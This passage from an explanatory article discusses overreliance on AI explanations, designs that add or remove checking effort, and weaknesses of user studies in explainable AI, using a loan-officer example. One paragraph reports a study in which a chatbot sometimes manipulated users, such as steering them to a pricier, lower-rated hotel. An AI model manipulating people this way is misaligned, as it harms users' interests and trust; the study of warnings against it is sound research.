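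Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload from the model's numbers distracted participants from the apartment itself. The loan officer might likewise study the bars on her chart so closely that she misses an extra zero in an income figure.

### Making checks cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they would gain from a correct answer. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's output without checking it.

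For example, suppose the AI is wrong about one file in five, and the loan officer would spend up to ten minutes to avoid a mistake. A check that always finds the error is worth two minutes of her time (10 minutes / 5). She will check the output if the explanation lets her do it in one minute, but will accept it unchecked if she has to reread the file for four minutes. If the AI improves until it is wrong about only one file in fifty, the check is worth 12 seconds, and she may stop checking.

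The researchers tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which took the most effort to solve without help, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check than the highlighted path and led to more overreliance, about as much as predictions alone.

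In the most obvious version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's mistakes. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay to get the explanation. They valued it more in medium mazes than in small ones, and they valued highlighted paths more than written directions. This supports the idea that people care about how much effort an explanation saves.

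The account fits the logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where checking the argument may have been about as hard as answering the question. But mazes are an unusually favourable test, because a path through a wall proves that the AI is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations such as SHAP's don't necessarily show whether a prediction is true, and this also applies to the loan officer's chart. Fok argues that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the AI's answer easy to verify.

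Whether the officer checks depends on how she benefits from checking as well as how much effort it takes. A wrong refusal may lose the applicant a home without affecting the officer, so even a quick check may not seem worth her time.

### Adding effort on purpose

Another approach is to make it harder to accept the AI's output without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such designs cognitive forcing functions. Doctors use similar methods, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

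The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

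| | No AI | Explanation straight away | Added effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The added effort reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong. But people with the AI still did much worse on those meals than people without it.

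Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also seem to have become less accurate when the AI was right. The published averages imply that in those cases they were correct about 67% of the time with the added effort and 72% without it.

According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often find the most effective of these designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome, but its published ratings are milder. People rated the designs with added effort as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the differences in trust and preference were not significant. They found the task no more difficult (2.84 with the added effort and 2.86 without it). People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

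Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding thinking with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, the added effort raised the share of decisions with both the right ingredient and the right replacement from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. Only the first increase was significant. The researchers conclude that the designs mainly helped people who were already better at the task. But testing each group separately doesn't establish that the gains differed. Both groups improved significantly, and by similar amounts, when only the choice of ingredient was counted.

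The people who enjoy thinking also trusted and liked the designs that required more effort significantly less, even though these designs helped them. The other group's ratings did not change significantly.

More effort doesn't always produce better decisions. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by favouring a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. Without warnings, people went along with 71.7% of its manipulative suggestions. A dismissible warning reduced this to 53.7%. When people had to write a reply to the warning before continuing, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly better than with no warning. With about 30 people per group, the study can't show that requiring a reply was worse than letting people dismiss the warning, but it gives no clear reason to require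 one. The paper also cites an experiment in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence.

### Which effort is worth removing?

Designers should remove the effort of finding and decoding information, such as looking for a legend on another page or turning written directions into a path through a maze, because it doesn't improve decisions. They should keep the effort of comparing the AI's output with evidence that doesn't come from the AI. If an explanation is so easy to use that people skip this comparison, lower cognitive load is a bad sign.

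Each bar on the loan officer's chart could link to the document behind it, so that she can check the debt figure against the bank statement in a few seconds. Some research supports this. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject more of its wrong answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well an AI's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and reports that improving an AI's score requires suitable information from outside the model.

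The bank could also ask the officer to decide before she sees the AI's decision, but doing this for all forty of her daily files would take a lot of time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most demanding designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Reasonable triggers would be an unusual combination of facts, like the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and low AI confidence. Low confidence can't be the only trigger, because the AI is sometimes wrong even when its confidence is high.

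### Use errors and harm

ISO says usability is relevant to minimising the risk and undesirable consequences of use errors. Its definition does not settle whether accepting a wrong AI output is a use error, but an evaluator can count these cases either way.

Measured usability depends on the goal the evaluator specifies. In the example of 100 applications, the explanations raise effectiveness from 78% to 80% if the goal is to make correct decisions. If the goal is to catch the AI's mistakes, effectiveness falls from 30% to 10%. Both calculations fit the ISO definition, so the same explanation can be more usable for making correct decisions but less usable for catching mistakes.

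Avoidance of harm from use is a separate outcome in the standard, and here it would cover the four additional applicants who receive a wrong decision because the officer accepted the AI's error. An evaluator should report these four even if overall success has risen, along with the six applicants for whom the explanations prevented a wrong override. If the bank tells regulators that its officers are a safeguard against the AI's mistakes, catching those mistakes has to be one of the specified goals.

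## How reliable are the user studies?

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people, and many of those tests are small or poorly described. Researchers largely agree on these faults, but disagree about how far automated checks can replace user studies.

### How rare are user studies?

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints. Excluding reviews, they found 18,254 papers with "XAI" or a phrase such as "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". They read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

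However, nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and the search terms don't include "user study" or "participants", two of the most common ways to describe such work. An abstract that said "In a user study with 40 loan officers, participants made fewer mistakes" would not have matched. Other papers may describe a user study only in the main text.

Other reviews count more papers with user studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) covers 220, all published by July 2022, and *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analyses 607. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, at least 3.3% of those papers would include user studies.

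Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classed 11% of the papers as including a user study. This figure is rough, because the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

User studies are rare, but "fewer than 1%" is probably too low. Suh and colleagues point out that the share would be only 7% even if their estimate were ten times too low. They could get a better estimate by reading a random sample of the papers their second search left out. Some of those papers may not need a user study, for example if scientists used an explanation to make a discovery that other experts can check directly.

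### What reviewers found in the studies

Of the 128 papers with human tests, 13 didn't give the number of participants, and some relied on only two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also found that many researchers simply asked people whether something was explainable, or compared their explanation with an obviously worse one, such as a text with grammatical errors.

Pičulin and colleagues similarly report that most of the studies in their larger collection lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a baseline or a placebo explanation, and that the participants and settings in most of them bear little resemblance to real ones. Collins, in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, describes asking many researchers for their data and materials. About 20% sent them within a day, but most never replied. This is one person's experience, though it fits the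 wider finding about reproducibility.

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviews 73 papers describing 77 user studies. Only 19 of the papers share an evaluation framework, such as a questionnaire, with another paper in the sample. If one bank measures its officers' satisfaction with a published scale and another writes its own question, nobody can tell from the scores which officers were more satisfied.

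The 77 studies covered 30 properties. Researchers measured trust in the AI in 46 studies and satisfaction with the explanation in 22, but task performance in only 20. The search terms included "trust", which probably inflated the count for trust. The sample may look better than the field as a whole, because Kim and colleagues excluded studies that had only one participant or made no comparison.

Researchers also tend to test explanations without first finding out what users need. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) compared 53 publications with ISO's process for human-centred design, which includes studying the context of use. About 85% of the publications involved people in evaluation, but only 28% involved them in studying the context, and 17% did both.

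*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers and kept 82. It excluded 84 that had no user study. Of the other 190, it excluded 39 that didn't evaluate the explanation, 19 that left out necessary details and 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training judging breast cancer predictions.

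They excluded another 19 because the AI was simulated, which is a more debatable decision. A simulation lets researchers choose exactly when the AI is wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues did with food photographs. But explanations written for a simulation may be clearer than those real software can produce.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but gives no useful information about the AI's output. For example, the loan officer could see a chart of the reasons for the decision about another applicant, or the sentence "The system rejected this application because its analysis indicated rejection."

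A placebo helps researchers separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation. Suppose officers' average satisfaction is 3.0 out of 5 with the prediction alone, 3.6 with a placebo chart and 3.8 with the real chart. Of the 0.8 points gained with the real chart, 0.6 come from seeing any chart and only 0.2 from this chart's content. Without the placebo group, researchers could attribute all 0.8 points to the content.

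Accuracy could show the same pattern if an extra item on the screen makes people slow down and look more carefully. The factory experiment on product defects could have tested this with a placebo heatmap that had its coloured spot in a random place. If workers had improved with that too, the gain could not have come from knowing where the AI saw a defect.

A placebo can't replace the prediction-only baseline, because it may mislead people. If officers are right 70% of the time with predictions alone, 64% with the placebo and 71% with the real chart, the real chart beats the placebo by 7 points, but 6 of those points come from the placebo making officers less accurate.

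### How many participants are enough?

Among the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, those with the most relevant participants tended to be smaller. Studies with expert users averaged 24 participants, and the smallest had two. Studies with people who were not the intended users averaged 165.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chart raises officers' accuracy by 5 percentage points. Half the officers will see predictions alone and half will also see the chart. Individual officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The usual approximation is:

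Officers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

= 2 × 7.84 × (10 / 5)² = 62.7

The bank needs 63 officers in each group, or 126 in total. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 5 points. Detecting a gain half that size would require four times as many officers.

With 24 officers, 12 in each group, the bank would have a little over a one-in-five chance of detecting the 5-point gain. The observed difference would have to be at least 8 points to be statistically significant, so any significant gain would be larger than the real one.

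In a within-subjects design, 32 officers are enough if their individual gains have a standard deviation of 10 points.

Measuring how well officers catch the AI's errors takes more people than measuring their overall accuracy. If each officer sees only five wrong outputs, each one she misses lowers her score by 20 points, so scores will vary widely. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the bank would need 98 officers per group to detect a 10-point difference. A study large enough to measure overall accuracy can therefore be too small to show whether an explanation increases overreliance.

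### Other threats to the results

Testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a researcher compares accuracy, time, trust, satisfaction and the six NASA-TLX scales, and the explanation affects none of them. If the ten outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The outcomes are usually somewhat correlated, which lowers this figure, but the researcher should still name the main outcome before collecting data.

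When all participants see the conditions in the same order, improvement from practice can look like a benefit of the explanation. This may have happened in the egg-cooking study. If officers improve by 5 points in their second session regardless of what they see, and all of them get the chart in that session, a useless chart will appear to add 5 points.

Researchers often recruit online workers because experts are expensive and hard to find. In 33 of the 77 studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, the participants were not the intended users. An online worker standing in for a loan officer may not know whether 12,000 euros is a lot of debt for a nurse, and loses nothing by approving a bad loan. A study of such workers could overstate how much a chart helps loan officers if the chart supplies knowledge the workers lack, or understate it if the chart takes knowledge to interpret. Sometimes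 the results carry over quite well, as they did when Senoner and colleagues repeated their factory task online.

A single short session shows how people use an explanation when it is new. On the first day, an officer may spend two minutes on each chart because she is learning to read it. A month later she may need 20 seconds, or may have stopped looking. The first day's results could therefore exaggerate both the time explanations take and their benefit.

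Researchers also sometimes treat "no significant difference" as proof of no effect. Suppose officers are 3 points more accurate with the chart, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −5 to +11. The difference isn't significant, but the chart could be slightly harmful or very useful. To claim that it makes no meaningful difference, the researcher should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, such as 2 points either way, and show that the whole interval lies within that range. Weerts and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SHAP explanations, but few other researchers who found no difference have done so.

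### How could the studies improve?

At the 2025 seminar on evaluating explainable AI, Stumpf and colleagues designed several example studies. In one, nurses choose which patient should get the only free bed in intensive care. Each nurse decides alone, then sees the AI's ranking of the patients and decides again. One group sees only the ranking, and two others also see an explanation, with a different kind for each group. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report performance separately for its right and wrong outputs. Afterwards, the nurses rate their satisfaction and task load.

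This design avoids several common faults, but a nurse who makes ten decisions will see only two AI errors. In another example, about diagnosing tumours, the seminar participants recommended three errors in 20 images, because more could quickly destroy users' trust. Researchers therefore need either many participants or long sessions to learn how people handle mistakes. According to the seminar report, researchers also rarely repeat studies of explanations to check whether the results hold.

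Moshkovitz and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, because researchers develop explanation methods before deciding what they are for. Of the 617 papers in their survey, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% contained a formal definition of what it was meant to achieve. Their checklist for papers asks for:

- a precise definition of the goal
- claims that an experiment could refute
- a test of whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour
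- a concrete real-world use
- an evaluation with users in the intended setting.

They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a good theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could see accuracy rising on shared benchmarks, while researchers who work on explanations have no comparably clear sign of progress. That is a good answer, but it also suggests that better definitions won't be enough. Measuring task success repeatedly on the same tasks would show researchers whether explanations are improving.

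### Can automated metrics replace people?

Automated metrics are much cheaper than user studies. For example, a program can check fidelity, meaning whether an explanation matches the AI's behaviour, by removing the input that the explanation marks as most important and seeing whether the AI's output changes. By the language model's count, 56% of the 617 papers tested fidelity, about five times the share that ran user studies.

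Pičulin and colleagues want researchers to rely less on such metrics. Suh and colleagues regard them as circumstantial evidence at best, and compare releasing an untested explanation to selling a drug without clinical trials. Moshkovitz and colleagues would accept a metric as a partial substitute if researchers first showed that it predicts people's performance on the task.

Automated metrics are most useful as a first filter. A bank testing 20 chart designs with 63 officers each would need 1,260 officers. Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking fidelity first, which could remove charts that misrepresent the AI before the bank recruits anyone. A small trial with substitute users can be a second filter. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes how researchers began with simplified tasks and substitute users when testing whether highlighted text helps conference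 organisers match papers with reviewers.

Passing a filter doesn't show that an explanation is usable. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist has already found but doesn't help with the diagnosis or the next step. A filter can also reject a useful explanation, such as a list of only the factors an applicant can change. The bank should therefore filter only on properties that the user's goal requires.

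### What should a study report?

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) recommends standard reporting guidelines for user studies. According to *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, many papers don't even say clearly what task the explanation is supposed to help with.

Moshkovitz and colleagues would judge explanations by whether they help people perform better rather than by whether people find them satisfying. A study has to measure both to support a claim about usability in the ISO sense. The table lists the minimum information readers need to check such a claim.

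| Item | What to report | Example for the loan chart |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Number, experience and recruitment, and how they differ from the intended users | 126 loan officers from one bank, all with at least a year's experience |
| Goal | The outcome people are trying to achieve | Lend to applicants who will repay and refuse those who won't |
| Context | Setting, training, stakes and length of use | Normal office work for two weeks, after 30 minutes of training |
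| Baseline | What the comparison group sees | The same predictions without the chart |
| Success | Accuracy and completeness, with separate results for right and wrong AI outputs | Correct decisions on old loans with known outcomes, and the share of AI errors caught |
| Time | What the clock includes | Minutes from opening a file to deciding, including reading the chart |
| Load | The measure, its version and when people answered | Raw NASA-TLX at the end of each day |
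| Satisfaction | The questionnaire and what people rated | Explanation Satisfaction Scale, for the chart only |

The researchers should also give a confidence interval for each difference between the groups and say which outcome they chose in advance as the main one. A second bank could then see, for instance, that the result comes from experienced officers with two weeks' practice, and that it would need to run its own test before giving the chart to trainees.
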